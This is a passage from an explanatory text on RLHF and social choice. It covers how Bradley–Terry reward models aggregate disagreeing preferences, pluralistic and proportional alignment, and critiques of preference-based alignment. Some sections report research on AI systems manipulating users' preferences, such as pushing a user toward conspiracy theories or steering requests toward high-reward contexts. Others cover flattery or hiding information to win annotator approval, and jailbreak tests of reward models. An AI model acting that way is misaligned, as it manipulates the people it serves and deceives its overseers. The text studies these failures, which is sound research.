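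Keeping the scores separate also helps even if they are later combined. A developer who decides to change the harmlessness limit to 0.5 can retrain without collecting new judgements, whereas a reward model trained on overall choices has the old trade-off built in. When something goes wrong, the separate scores show which goal the system sacrificed. Vamplew and colleagues add that a system with explicit goals can detect when it faces a trade-off unlike any in its training. They imagine a parrot that gets loose in an automated factory. The system recognises an animal but has never had to weigh an animal's safety against damage to products, so it tries to reach a responsible person or shuts down safely.

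These benefits depend on the developer naming the right attributes. Annotators who judge answers overall can take tact or originality into account even if nobody listed them, but a sum or limit built from helpfulness and harmlessness leaves out whatever neither score measures. A developer can reduce this risk by adding an overall preference score, but this counts some qualities twice.

Letting users pick from a set of policies delays combining the goals the longest. It suits choices that affect only the user, such as how long or blunt an answer should be, but not harmlessness. If the security expert could choose a policy that ignored harmlessness, an attacker could too, and the people whose systems the code might damage would have no say.

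## Combining the preferences of people who disagree

A developer who trains one reward model on many people's choices has to merge their preferences into one score per answer. For example, 100 people might judge three answers to a prompt. Sixty rank them A, B, C from best to worst, and forty rank them B, C, A. Each ranking is complete and consistent, and nobody makes mistakes.

| Contest | Result |
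|---|---|
| A against B | A wins 60–40 |
| A against C | A wins 60–40 |
| B against C | B wins 100–0 |

Majorities prefer answer A to B and A to C. But a Bradley–Terry model fitted to an equal number of comparisons for each pair scores B highest, 0.31 above A and 1.55 above C. If the starting model gives the three answers equally often and β = 0.1, the trained model gives B 95% of the time.

### Bradley–Terry as a voting rule

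B comes first because it has the highest average win rate. It wins 40% of its comparisons with A and all of those with C, for an average of 70%. A averages 60% and C 20%. This average is called the Borda score, after Jean-Charles de Borda, who proposed a voting rule based on it in the eighteenth century.

The survey *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, by Daniel Halpern and colleagues, proves that an unrestricted Bradley–Terry fit always ranks answers by Borda score. In an unrestricted fit, each answer gets its own score, which can take any value. The proof assumes unlimited comparisons, with both answers in each comparison drawn independently from the same pool. An answer drawn against itself counts as half a win.

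1. Training minimises the average of −log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected)). If the developer raises r(y) slightly, this loss changes at a rate proportional to the average of σ(r(y) − r(z)) − P(y beats z), where z is a random answer from the pool.
2. At the minimum that rate is zero for every answer. Therefore Borda(y) = the average over z of σ(r(y) − r(z)).
3. Let f(t) be the average over z of σ(t − r(z)). The function f is the same for every answer, and it rises with t because σ does. Since Borda(y) = f(r(y)), the answer with the higher Borda score always has the higher reward.

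Step 2 implies that the fitted model predicts every answer's average win rate correctly, even when it gets individual contests wrong. In the example, it predicts that B beats A 58% of the time and beats C 82% of the time. The average of 70% is correct, but B loses to A more often than it wins.

Ernst Zermelo published the equation in step 2 in a 1929 paper on scoring tournaments, and Bradley and Terry later rediscovered it. Lowell Anderson and colleagues stated the general result in 2009. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell applied it to RLHF in *Distributional Preference Learning* (2023).

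### How the sampled answers decide the winner

As with IPO's win rates, the ranking depends on which answers are in the pool. If the developer removes C, A beats B 60–40 and gets the higher reward. But B comes first whenever C makes up more than a fifth of the sampled answers.

Near-duplicates can have the same effect. Language models often produce many paraphrases of the same answer, and people who compare two paraphrases split about evenly. If the pool contains A, C and four versions of B, each version of B averages only 58%, because most of its opponents are other versions of B. A still averages 60%, so it overtakes B.

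*Clone-Robust AI Alignment* (2025) proves that the standard fit is sensitive to near-duplicates in this way and proposes a weighted version that isn't. Each answer's weight is the share of the space of possible answers that lies closer to it than to any other answer in the pool, so answers in a crowded region get small weights. Each comparison is then weighted by the product of its two answers' weights. In an experiment with neural networks, near-duplicates changed the standard rewards significantly more than the weighted ones.

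The guarantee assumes that people's choices change gradually as an answer changes. A typo can break that assumption. If C is B with an embarrassing spelling mistake, everyone may prefer B even though the texts are almost identical. The developer also has to choose how to measure the distance between answers, and that choice affects the weights. In the example, it still determines whether C counts for more than a fifth of the pool.

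Some developers take a majority vote on each pair of answers before they fit the reward model. Every contest then counts as 100–0, even if the majority was only 51%, so an answer's average win rate is the share of its contests that it wins. Ranking options by the number of majority contests they win is known as Copeland's rule, so a step that looks like data cleaning changes the voting rule. In the example, A wins two contests, B wins one and C wins none, so A comes first.

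A contest also comes out 100–0 when the developer collects only one label per pair. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026) cites a result that RLHF respects pairwise majorities if a single evaluator labels each comparison, but this "majority" may be one person's preference. If a different randomly chosen person judged each of A's two contests, A would win both only 36% of the time.

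### Hidden context

Siththaranjan and colleagues use "hidden context" for anything that affects an annotator's choice but isn't an input to the reward model. Examples include the annotator's identity, the standard the annotator was applying, and random errors of judgement. By the Borda theorem, the reward model averages over all of them in the same way.

In one hypothetical example, an assistant helps students apply to American colleges. Most of its users come from well-off families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a form of aid for low-income students. If 80% of users lose 1 unit of utility from seeing the information and the other 20% gain 20, the information is worth 3.2 units per user on average. But answers that include it lose 80% of comparisons, so the assistant learns to leave it out.

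The learned order does match the order of average utility if people's departures from the average follow the same distribution for every answer and are independent between answers (the distribution must also meet a mild technical requirement). The Pell Grant example breaks this condition because people differ much more about the grant than about other content.

Following the majority wouldn't fix the problem in general. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that the learned order can be wrong even when the majority is right about every pair. This happens in the opening example if the sixty value A, B and C at 10, 1 and 0, and the forty value them at 0, 2 and 1. The averages are 6, 1.4 and 0.4, so their order matches the majority's preference on every pair, but the learned reward still ranks B first. Siththaranjan and colleagues also prove that no algorithm can always recover the order of average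 utility from comparisons, however many it gets.

Siththaranjan and colleagues point out that catering to the people with the most extreme preferences can be dangerous, so giving little weight to strong feelings is not always a fault.

Voters have long known that they can manipulate Borda's rule, and annotators could do the same. If the sixty people who favour A falsely claim to prefer C to B, B's average falls from 70% to 40% and C's rises to 50%. A's average stays at 60%, so A now comes first.

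### When a unanimous preference loses

Borda's rule at least preserves unanimous preferences. If everyone ranks A above B, A beats any third answer at least as often as B does, so A has the higher average. But a real reward model computes scores from shared parameters so that it can score new answers, and this sharing can break the guarantee.

In *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback*, Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2024) test linear reward models, which score an answer by a weighted sum of fixed features, against two standards from voting theory. Pareto optimality requires a higher reward for A than for B if everyone prefers A. Pairwise majority consistency requires the rewards to agree with every majority preference whenever those preferences form a ranking. Even the unrestricted Bradley–Terry model fails the second standard, as the opening example shows. The linear version fails both,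 as does every linear method that uses a loss function from a broad family.

A small example shows how unanimity can fail. All annotators like accuracy, 60% of them like long answers and 40% like short ones. The data contain two kinds of comparison:

- Two answers are equally accurate and one is 100 words longer. The longer one wins 60% of the time.
- One answer is a step more accurate and 1,000 words longer. It wins 90% of the time, because three quarters of the people who dislike length put up with it for the accuracy.

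A linear Bradley–Terry model fits both percentages exactly. The first implies a weight of log(0.6/0.4) = 0.41 for each extra 100 words. At that rate, 1,000 extra words add 4.05 to the reward, but a 90% win rate requires a total reward difference of only 2.20. To fit both, the model gives a step of accuracy a weight of −1.86. It therefore scores the less accurate of two equally long answers higher, although every annotator would choose the more accurate one.

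Direct comparisons of accuracy would correct this if the data contained enough of them. However, Ge and colleagues prove that unanimity can fail even when the data include every annotator's choice on every pair. A more flexible model could also learn that the effect of length levels off, but unanimity can still fail. *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment* (Nasipuri, Chowdhury and Roy, 2026) reports that Hollender and Kraiczy have extended this result to polynomial rewards of limited degree. They also found that spreading comparisons evenly across directions restores unanimity but not majority consistency.

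Ge and colleagues designed a rule that meets both standards. It fills the ranking one place at a time, taking answers in Copeland's order and placing one only if some linear reward could put it there without overruling a unanimous preference. The rule works only if a suitable linear ranking exists, which Ge and colleagues ensure by assuming that each annotator's own ranking is linear.

Nasipuri and colleagues drop that assumption. They found a wrong value in Ge and colleagues' proof, but they say it can be corrected and the result stands. Their method lets each answer's reward depart from the linear formula by an amount called "slack", and finds the smallest total slack that satisfies both standards. If majorities form cycles, the method leaves out enough of them to break the cycles. Suppose three answers have a single feature with values 0, 1 and 2, and everybody ranks the answer with value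 1 first, 2 second and 0 last. No linear reward can produce that order, but a weight of 1 with a slack of 1.001 for the first-ranked answer can.

Slack applies only to particular answers, so it doesn't help with new ones. Nasipuri and colleagues therefore have a second version that also penalises the linear part of the reward for each comparison it gets wrong. On a deliberation dataset with labels from individual annotators, this version's linear reward had 16.12% fewer violations than a linear Bradley–Terry model. However, the linear reward, which is the one a developer could deploy, still conflicts with some majority preferences.

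### The welfare that comparisons can lose

Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, ask how much worse off people can be when a developer learns from their comparisons instead of their utilities. They define a method's distortion as the worst-case ratio of the highest average utility any policy could reach to the average utility of the trained policy. If the distortion is 2, people may get only half of the highest possible average utility.

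They assume that every person's utilities lie between 0 and 1, and that a person chooses A over B with probability σ(k × (u(A) − u(B))). As in Sun and colleagues' experiments, k measures how reliably people pick what they prefer.

Some loss is unavoidable. With k = 5, suppose 20% of people value A at 1 and B at 0, while 80% value A at 0 and B at 0.1. The first group almost always chooses A. The second group has a weaker preference and chooses B 62% of the time. Overall the two answers tie, although A is worth 0.20 on average and B only 0.08. If the pool contains one answer like A and many like B, every comparison is a tie and A can be picked only by chance.

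Gölz and colleagues prove that if each person contributes one comparison, no method can guarantee a distortion below

(k/2) × (1 + e^(−k)) / (1 − e^(−k)),

which is 2.5 for k = 5. NLHF, which trains a policy that no rival beats more than half the time, achieves exactly this bound. RLHF does not, and DPO has the same distortion as RLHF in their analysis. The table gives the bounds when k is large.

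| Setting | RLHF | NLHF |
|---|---|---|
| No KL penalty | Between about k and k²/4 | About k/2 |
| With a KL penalty | Can grow exponentially with k | About k/2 |
| With a KL penalty, when the two answers in a pair are not drawn independently | No limit | About k/2 |

The exponential loss arises when annotators mostly compare answers that the trained model can't give. Suppose k = 10 and 4,999 of every 5,000 people value C at 1, A at 0.1 and B at 0, while the remaining person values B at 1 and both A and C at 0. On average, A is worth 0.1 and B 0.0002. Both nearly always lose to C, but B loses slightly less often because its one supporter reliably picks it over C and is indifferent between A and C.

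If C appears 25,000 times as often as A or B in the data, comparisons with C largely determine the fitted rewards, and B gets a higher reward than A. Suppose the starting model produces A and B equally often, and C so rarely that the KL penalty rules it out. Training that pushes hard enough towards higher rewards will then make the model produce B, which gives people about a 500th of the utility of A.

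These numbers are extreme, and a worst case is a poor guide to typical performance. The example doesn't work when the comparison answers come from the starting model, and Gölz and colleagues leave open how badly RLHF can do in that case. Their measure also assumes that different people's utilities can be added up, which Lambert and colleagues listed among RLHF's unstated presumptions. The result still gives a reason to prefer NLHF that doesn't depend on cycles, since every individual in both examples has consistent utilities.

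The same analysis applies to Chatbot Arena, which fits a Bradley–Terry model to the votes of people with very different tasks. Gölz and colleagues warn that its top-ranked model could be much less useful on average than a lower-ranked one. They also worry that the Arena shows new and highly ranked models more often, because the fitted ranking depends on which models are compared with each other.

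### What pairwise choices hide about groups

A developer might hope to find the groups behind the disagreement and treat them separately. Pairwise percentages can't always reveal them. Compare two populations:

| | Half of the people | The other half | Share who rank B first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Population 1 | A, B, C | C, B, A | 0% |
| Population 2 | B, A, C | C, A, B | 50% |

In both populations, people split 50–50 on every pair of answers, so someone who sees only these percentages can't tell whether B is nobody's favourite or the favourite of half the population.

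The solution is to record which choices came from the same person. In Population 1, the people who choose A over B also choose B over C, while in Population 2 they choose C over B. According to *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, two comparisons per person are enough to identify the groups under certain assumptions about the form of their rewards. Raheja and Pochhi cite a stricter result, under which developers need rankings of at least three answers.

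If the same annotators already label many pairs, the developer can link each person's choices just by storing an anonymous identifier with each label. The time a person takes to choose may also give some information about how strong their preference is.

### Learning a distribution of scores

Siththaranjan and colleagues' own remedy, distributional preference learning, needs no information about who made each choice. The reward model predicts a range of utilities for each answer, either as a bell curve or as probabilities for a fixed list of values. With bell curves of mean m and standard deviation s,

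P(A chosen over B) = Φ((m(A) − m(B)) / √(s(A)² + s(B)²)).

A wide curve indicates that something hidden affects how people judge the answer. To measure this across a dataset, the researchers calculate what share of the variation in utility the answers themselves explain.

They tested the method on Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data. Annotators had judged some pairs for helpfulness and others for harmlessness, and the researchers mixed the two sets without labelling them for the model. The explained share was 0.89 for the helpfulness data, 0.77 for the harmlessness data and 0.53 for the mixture. With the fixed list of values, the figures were 0.63, 0.53 and 0.41. The mixture scored lowest both times, but no single threshold separates mixed from unmixed data.

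The researchers then used jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to trick a model into giving a harmful answer. For each jailbreak, they checked whether the reward model scored a harmful answer above a safe one. The cautious versions in the table score each answer by the 1st percentile of its utility, near the bottom of the range, instead of by its average.

| Reward model | Training data | Prefers the harmful answer | Accuracy on helpfulness |
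|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Helpfulness | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Standard | Harmlessness | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Standard | Mixed | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Bell curve | Mixed | 30.5% | 68.4% |
| Bell curve, cautious | Mixed | 20.3% | 66.4% |
| Fixed values | Mixed | 32.1% | 66.2% |
| Fixed values, cautious | Mixed | 13.4% | 66.2% |

Predicting a distribution alone made the reward model slightly worse at resisting jailbreaks, and it improved only when the researchers added caution. The improvement therefore came from deciding how to treat disagreement, which the distribution makes possible. Caution suits this case because one of the two standards is avoiding harm, but on a political question it could penalise any answer that some people dislike. These figures describe the choices of reward models, not the behaviour of chatbots trained on them.

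### Protecting the worst-off group and personalising

In 2024, Souradip Chakraborty and colleagues proposed MaxMin-RLHF, which trains the policy to maximise the satisfaction of the least satisfied group. If first, second and third choices in the opening example are worth 2, 1 and 0, the best policy under this objective outputs A a third of the time and B two thirds, and both groups average 4/3.

A group of one person would have as much influence on this result as a group of forty, so the developer has to decide who counts as a group. The rule also compares satisfaction between groups, which requires a common scale. Kim, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond RLHF and NLHF*, object that such methods generally need to know which group each annotator belongs to, and developers often don't know this. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) credits max-min and personalised methods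 with making the aggregation rule more explicit, but cautions that some links to social choice theory are not yet settled practice.

Personalised reward models avoid a single compromise between users. Training a separate model for each person would need too much data, so developers typically learn a few reward components from everyone's data and estimate how much weight each user gives them. If users fall into a few types, a handful of comparisons can be enough to identify a user's type. For example, if there are two types and users' choices match their type 75% of the time, five comparisons identify the right type 90% of the time. Users would have to make more comparisons if their tastes varied along many dimensions.

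Halpern and colleagues have also proposed fitting a small set of reward models whose combined choices reproduce the observed percentages, without first sorting annotators into groups. A system can then show several answers, write a consensus statement, or pick the reward model that suits the user. Matching the percentages doesn't guarantee that the reward models correspond to real groups, because Populations 1 and 2 both fit the same data.

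Personalisation can give everyone in the opening example their favourite answer. However, *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* notes that personalisation could narrow what users see and reinforce the views they already hold, and some researchers have called for limits on it.

### Answers in proportion to support

Kim and colleagues want each answer to appear roughly as often as people rank it first. They object that when the KL penalty is negligible, both RLHF and NLHF always give the more popular of two answers, even if people split 50.1% to 49.9%.

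Pairwise data don't show how many people rank an answer first, but they set an upper limit. If 40% of people prefer B to A, no more than 60% can have A as their favourite. Kim and colleagues compute this limit for each answer from the comparison it does worst in, and their policy gives answers in proportion to their limits. In the opening example the limits are 60% for A, 40% for B and 0% for C, so the policy matches the true shares. In Populations 1 and 2 all the limits are 50%, so the policy gives each answer a third of the time, which is two thirds of the fair share for an answer that half the people rank first.

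The best guarantee any method based on pairwise choices can give an answer is 2/M of its fair share, where M is the number of answers. That is two-thirds for three answers and a tenth for 20. Kim and colleagues also prove that proportionality conflicts with always choosing a Condorcet winner. Their method has a setting that shifts it gradually from one aim to the other.

A test of the new method used 1,297 people's rankings of 20 films. RLHF and NLHF both chose films that people preferred to a random film about 77% of the time, but gave some people's favourites no chance. The most proportional version of the new method gave every film at least 49% of its fair share, and people preferred its choices to a random film 60% of the time. Groups that misreported their preferences gained an average of 6.1 percentage points for their favourite under RLHF, 1.2 under NLHF, and less than 0.1 under an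 intermediate version of the new method.

The results for language models are weaker. On artificial questions about favourite colours, the most proportional version raised the minimum share from zero to 9% but lowered the win rate from 86% under DPO to 62%. On more realistic prompts with groups that preferred different styles, the minimum share rose from 38% to 50% and the win rate hardly changed. For groups that preferred different levels of expertise, the minimum share rose only from 13% to 14%. GPT-4.1 supplied the preferences on the realistic prompts and classified the answers, so those tests involved no human groups.

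A proportional policy also doesn't know who is asking. The next table applies each rule to the opening example, without a KL penalty.

| Rule | What the model gives | People who get their first choice | People who get their last choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Borda, as in standard RLHF | B | 40% | 0% |
| Copeland or NLHF | A | 60% | 40% |
| Max-min, with 2, 1 and 0 points | A ⅓, B ⅔ | 47% | 13% |
| Proportional | A 60%, B 40% | 52% | 24% |
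| Personalised | A to the sixty, B to the forty | 100% | 0% |

Proportional answers give fewer people their favourite than always giving A would. They make more sense when the same people use a model repeatedly, or when a variety of views is valuable in itself.

### The case for one shared score

Defenders of standard RLHF can use the same table, because B is nobody's last choice, whereas A is the last choice of forty people. *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (2025) presents a similar case as a defect. Two of five people rank red above green and green above blue, while the other three rank blue above red and red above green. Borda's rule picks red, although a majority would rather have blue. But red is everyone's first or second choice, and a developer who must give everybody the same answer may reasonably prefer it. A drawback of favouring compromise is that a distinctive answer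 that some people love and others hate will score badly. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) suggests that this may help explain why models feel like "the safe average".

The choice of rule matters less when people largely agree. If everyone has the same ranking, Borda, Copeland and NLHF all select the same answer. InstructGPT's success with contractors who had supplied no training data suggests that people rank answers to many everyday requests in nearly the same way. But users may disagree even when contractors agree, because a developer's contractors may not be representative of its users.

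A more general defence is that every rule has faults. *AI Alignment and Social Choice* (2023) applies Kenneth Arrow's impossibility theorem to RLHF. With three or more options, no method of turning every possible set of individual rankings into a collective ranking can meet three conditions at once: respecting unanimity, ranking any two options only by how people rank those two, and not letting one person dictate the result. Borda's rule breaks the second condition, which is why removing C changed the order of A and B. Copeland's rule can break it too.

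The same paper applies Amartya Sen's theorem that a rule that respects unanimous preferences, whatever people want, can guarantee at most one person the final say over a private matter. A developer who promises users control over their own answers may therefore have to give them an answer that everyone, including them, likes less than another available one.

*Mapping Social Choice Theory to RLHF* (2024) argues that RLHF differs from an election in ways that affect how social choice theorems apply. Voters usually judge a fixed list of candidates, but a reward model must score answers nobody has seen, for people who gave no feedback. Personalised models partly avoid Arrow's problem because they don't need a collective ranking.

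Some rules are better than others despite Arrow's theorem. A linear Bradley–Terry model can violate unanimity, which every standard voting rule respects. A developer can also choose which fault to accept. Borda's rule suits a model that should offend as few people as possible, if the developer controls which answers are compared. Taking majority labels first suits a developer who wants the result to depend less on which answers are compared and accepts that a large minority may get its last choice.

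## Deciding whether preferences are the right target

Even if a developer measured everyone's preferences without error and combined them by a rule everyone accepted, it would still be an open question whether a model should satisfy them. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of Alice, who has health problems and asks her AI assistant to refuse any future request for unhealthy food. Later she tells it to disregard that and help her order fast food. Each request expresses what she wanted at the time, so better measurement wouldn't show which one the assistant should follow.

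Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that satisfying preferences is the wrong goal for AI systems, but they still want developers to collect preferences as evidence of what people value. A doctor similarly uses a high temperature as evidence of an infection, but aims to cure the infection. Preferences can therefore be useful evidence even if an argument shows that satisfying them is the wrong goal.

### The four theses of preferentism

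Preferentism, as Zhi-Xuan and colleagues describe it, is a cluster of four theses. Most approaches to alignment assume at least two of them.

| Thesis | Main argument against it | Proposed replacement |
|---|---|---|
| People act, roughly, to maximise a utility function that represents their preferences. | People make systematic errors, and a utility function leaves out the reasons behind their preferences. | Models of how people with limited time and attention get from values to decisions |
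| Rational agents maximise expected utility, so developers should design and analyse AI systems on that basis. | Rationality doesn't require it, and the theory doesn't tell anyone which preferences are worth having. | Tools with a limited scope, and systems that can reason about norms |
| A system is aligned with one person if it acts to satisfy that person's preferences. | Preferences change, conflict across contexts and may be unacceptable. | Standards suited to the system's role |
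| A system is aligned with many people if it acts to satisfy their combined preferences. | The total can permit harm to a minority, and no developer has both the ability and the incentive to maximise it for everyone. | Norms that the people affected negotiate |

The first thesis concerns how to infer preferences from behaviour. Bradley–Terry treats people's errors as random, but many are systematic. For example, people fear a loss more than they value an equal gain. A developer could try to learn the errors along with the preferences, but can't tell from behaviour alone whether a person is pursuing their goals or consistently acting against them. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest assuming that people make good use of limited time and attention, so that a decision made after long thought counts for more than a snap judgement. A better model of people would answer this criticism, which is about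 how developers interpret the evidence.

Part of the argument against the second thesis relies on incomparable options. A simpler part is that expected utility theory covers how people should pursue what they want, but not whether they should want it. Someone who wants to humiliate a colleague, for example, can have perfectly consistent preferences. The theory also rules out very little, since even a system that does nothing maximises some utility function.

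### Several meanings of one word

Mathematically, a preference is just an ordering of two options. The ordering might represent a tendency to choose one option over the other, liking it more, or judging it better all things considered.

Amartya Sen complained about this ambiguity in his 1977 essay *Rational Fools*. He wrote that economists assign a person a single ordering and expect it to describe the person's interests, welfare, moral views and actual choices. He distinguished sympathy from commitment. You act from sympathy when someone's suffering upsets you, so helping them also makes you feel better. You act from commitment when you help because you think the suffering is wrong, even at a cost to yourself. A person acting from commitment may knowingly choose the option that is worse for them, so their choice is a poor guide to their welfare.

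In *Preference, Value, Choice, and Welfare* (2012), the philosopher Daniel Hausman defines a preference as a total comparative evaluation, which takes into account everything the person considers relevant, including moral duties. Choices also depend on beliefs, so they don't define preferences in this sense. For example, an annotator who prefers true answers will choose a false one if it seems true. Satisfying a preference also doesn't necessarily make anyone better off. Hausman holds that people's preferences are good evidence of what benefits them when they are trying to benefit themselves, are well informed and judge such matters competently.

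RLHF annotators usually judge which answer follows the instructions better, or which is less harmful, rather than choosing for themselves. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues call this a "goodness-of-a-kind" judgement, like a vegetarian's judgement of which of two steaks is better cooked. They conclude that RLHF already trains models towards standards such as helpfulness, although developers describe it as alignment with preferences.

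If so, dropping preferentism would change how developers interpret their data more than how they train models. It would still give them reason to avoid using the data for the wrong purpose. Suppose most people say they would enjoy a model that can generate copyrighted short stories. That is good evidence of what users would enjoy, but it doesn't show that the model should generate those stories, because nobody asked about the copyright holders' interests.

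### What a preference leaves out

Philosophers distinguish thin evaluative concepts, such as "good" and "better", from thick ones, such as "tactful", "cruel" and "healthy", which describe something as well as evaluating it. If you call a remark tactful, people learn something about how the speaker treated the listener, which they wouldn't if you only called it good. "Preferred" is thin, since it doesn't indicate why a person prefers one thing to another.

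The missing reason matters when a model has to predict a new choice. Suppose two annotators both choose a short explanation of a medicine over a long one. One is reading on a phone and wants something brief. The other thinks the long explanation talks down to patients. If the next comparison is between a long, respectful explanation and a short, condescending one, the two annotators will disagree, even though they made the same choice before.

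A defender can reply that comparisons with enough variety in length and tone would separate the two reasons. Reward models also start as language models, which have already learned something about condescension. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues accept that language models may approximate many evaluative concepts, but they object to treating every such concept as a feature that a model can simply detect. Judging whether an action was helpful, for instance, requires working out what the other person was trying to do and whether the action brought them closer to it.

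Preferences don't record people's reasons, which makes them less reliable as evidence about new cases. Collecting more data or asking people for their reasons can reduce this problem. The omission is more serious when the goal is to satisfy the preferences themselves. Suppose Alice prefers a particular salad only because she mistakenly believes it is good for her heart. Bringing her the salad satisfies her preference but does nothing for her health, which was her reason for wanting it.

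### From values to a decision

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose modelling human decisions in three stages: evaluate, commensurate and decide. To commensurate is to work out how different values weigh against one another in a given situation.

Suppose a teacher is writing a job reference for a student who missed several deadlines while ill. The teacher can mention only the deadlines, both the deadlines and the illness, or neither.

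**Evaluate.** The teacher considers each option under three thick concepts.

| Option | Honest? | Fair to the student? | Respects privacy? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deadlines only | Yes | No | Yes |
| Deadlines and illness | Yes | Yes | Only if the student agrees |
| Neither | Not entirely | Yes | Yes |

The employer will rely on the reference, so the teacher treats honesty as a requirement and ranks "neither" last. Without the student's agreement, choosing between the other two options means weighing fairness against privacy, and the teacher can't rank them because the two values aren't commensurate.

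The teacher asks the student, who agrees to the disclosure. Mentioning both the deadlines and the illness now satisfies all three values, so the teacher decides to mention both.

A preference dataset would record only that the teacher chose to mention the illness. A reward model might learn from this that references should explain absences, even when the student would object. Knowing the teacher's reasons also helps predict what the teacher would do elsewhere. In a farewell card to the same student, nobody needs a record of the missed deadlines, so the teacher would mention neither the deadlines nor the illness. The same values lead the teacher to rank the options differently in the two cases.

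The model describes how people decide and isn't a design for an AI system. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues say that people often skip the stages and act from habit. They also acknowledge that a system might not recover someone's concepts from their decisions alone. They haven't tested whether the model predicts choices better than an ordinary reward model, so for now it mainly shows what a reward leaves out.

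### Preferences that vary with context and time

People weigh values differently in different roles. Someone buying groceries can usually trade quality against price, and a scalar reward may represent that trade-off well enough. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues accept scalar rewards for narrow tasks like this, but they object to using a reward learned in one context as a guide to what the person wants overall.

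Giving the reward model the context as an extra input solves part of the problem. But a system that adds up rewards across contexts then has an incentive to steer users towards the contexts with higher rewards. If the expected reward is 8 when a user asks for a summary and 5 when the user asks for a difficult proof, the system can raise its total by steering the user towards summaries. This matters mainly for assistants that plan over long periods, because a system that handles each request separately has no such incentive.

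Preferences also change over time. People may learn new facts, find out what they enjoy, or take up an art form to learn to appreciate it. They may also stop wanting what they can't have, as Sen and the philosopher Martha Nussbaum observed of people living in deprivation. A person who has learned something arguably has better preferences than before, but that is harder to say of someone who has adapted to hardship. In both cases, the latest preferences are good evidence of what the person wants now, but they don't determine whether the earlier ones should still count.

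### When the system changes the preferences

An AI system can itself change a person's preferences. Carroll and colleagues model this with reward functions that can change in response to what the system does. In one example, a system can show Bob conspiracy theories or do nothing. Bob starts out disliking such material, so the first exposure is worth −100 to him. It also turns him into a conspiracy theorist, who values each further exposure at +100. If the system does nothing, he goes back to his original preferences.

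Suppose that doing nothing is worth 0 and the system acts ten times. If we score each exposure by Bob's preferences at the time, showing him conspiracy theories every time gives −100 for the first exposure and +100 for each of the other nine, a total of 800. The running total is 0 after two exposures and positive from the third onwards. The original Bob would value all ten exposures at −1,000 in total, and the converted Bob at +1,000.

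Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives that a designer might choose. The table applies them to Bob, starting from his original preferences.

| Objective | What counts | What the system does |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | Bob's view at each step | Always shows conspiracies |
| Final reward | The view Bob ends up with, applied to every step | Always shows conspiracies |
| Initial reward | Bob's view at the start, applied to every step | Does nothing |
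| Natural shifts | The views Bob would have had without the system | Does nothing |
| Constrained real-time reward | Bob's view at each step, provided the system doesn't alter how his preferences develop | Does nothing |
| Myopic reward | Bob's current view of the current step only | Does nothing |
| Privileged reward | Whichever view the designer considers correct | Depends on the designer |
| Unambiguous improvement | Every possible view, each of which must rate the result at least as good as doing nothing | Does nothing |

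Five of the eight objectives protect Bob from the change, but they would also prevent a change that was good for him. Suppose Bob hates his first exercise class but would love every class after it, and the numbers are the same as before. Those five objectives would keep him from starting. Carroll and colleagues point out that the influence may seem desirable if the story changes, even though the mathematics stays the same. A designer therefore can't determine which objective is right from the reward functions alone.

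Some of the five objectives also fail in other cases. If Bob is already a conspiracy theorist when the developer learns his preferences, the initial-reward objective keeps him one, even if he would otherwise have lost interest. Collecting his preferences again might not help, because he would ask for more of the same. In an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man longs to be a poet but would hate being one. A system that maximises his initial reward would push him to become a poet and remain one.

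Changing how far ahead the system plans doesn't reliably prevent harmful influence either. Carroll and colleagues analyse a case with no chance events, where a person has two possible sets of preferences and can switch permanently from one to the other. They prove that if the person's average reward can be higher after the switch than without it, a system that maximises real-time reward will cause the switch whenever its planning horizon is long enough. This is because any reward lost in making the switch is lost only once, while the gain continues. But a short horizon can favour clickbait, which attracts attention now and loses the user's trust later.

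Carroll and colleagues say that standard RLHF resembles the final-reward objective because annotators judge an answer after reading it. An answer that wins them over by flattery or by hiding information therefore gets full credit. Researchers have documented such flattery in language models, but the examples from Carroll and colleagues are simple, use invented numbers, and show only that these failures are possible. A model trained on single answers can gain by persuading an annotator within that answer, but not by changing someone's tastes over months. A system trained on long-term engagement could gain from changing those tastes.

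When a system influences its users' preferences, those preferences become less reliable as evidence and harder to justify as the goal. If the system has made users easier to please, their satisfaction partly measures how well it has influenced them.

### Better-informed preferences

The economist John Harsanyi offered an answer to some of these problems in a 1977 essay. He distinguished people's manifest preferences, which show in their behaviour, from their true preferences. People's true preferences are those they would have if they knew all the relevant facts, reasoned with the greatest possible care, and were in a state of mind suited to rational choice. He also excluded antisocial preferences, such as those based on sadism or envy, when adding up what is good for society. A system that followed true preferences wouldn't bring Alice the salad that fails to help her heart, or give Bob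 conspiracy theories if he wants them only because he believes false claims.

This defence handles errors of fact and reasoning well, and Zhi-Xuan and colleagues accept informed preferences as a partial solution. But they say it doesn't resolve changes in values that have nothing to do with information. For example, someone may choose a new way of life, or adapt to oppression, without learning anything new.

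*Full-Stack Alignment* (Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, 2025) raises a further objection to such "laundered" preferences. Somebody has to decide what counts as full information and which states of mind distort a choice, and preferences can't settle these questions. Excluding sadism is also a moral judgement. Harsanyi's defenders can reply that standards for careful reasoning are less controversial than standards for a good life. That is plausible, but the target then rests on norms as well as preferences.

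The computer scientist Stuart Russell argues in *Human Compatible* (2019) that a machine should aim only to satisfy human preferences, but should start out unsure what they are and learn about them from human behaviour. This uncertainty gives the machine a reason to ask questions and accept correction. Russell counts everything people care about as a preference, including the welfare of others, so his view doesn't assume that people are selfish.

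Uncertainty protects against a system that acts confidently on a poor estimate, but it doesn't settle which of a person's changing preferences should count. In the examples from Carroll and his co-authors, the system already knows what each version of Bob wants and how its actions would change him. Watching Bob for longer wouldn't help, because each version's behaviour reveals only that version's preferences. Russell, a co-author of the paper, had already warned in his book that machines might change people's preferences to make them easier to satisfy.

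### Norms suited to a role
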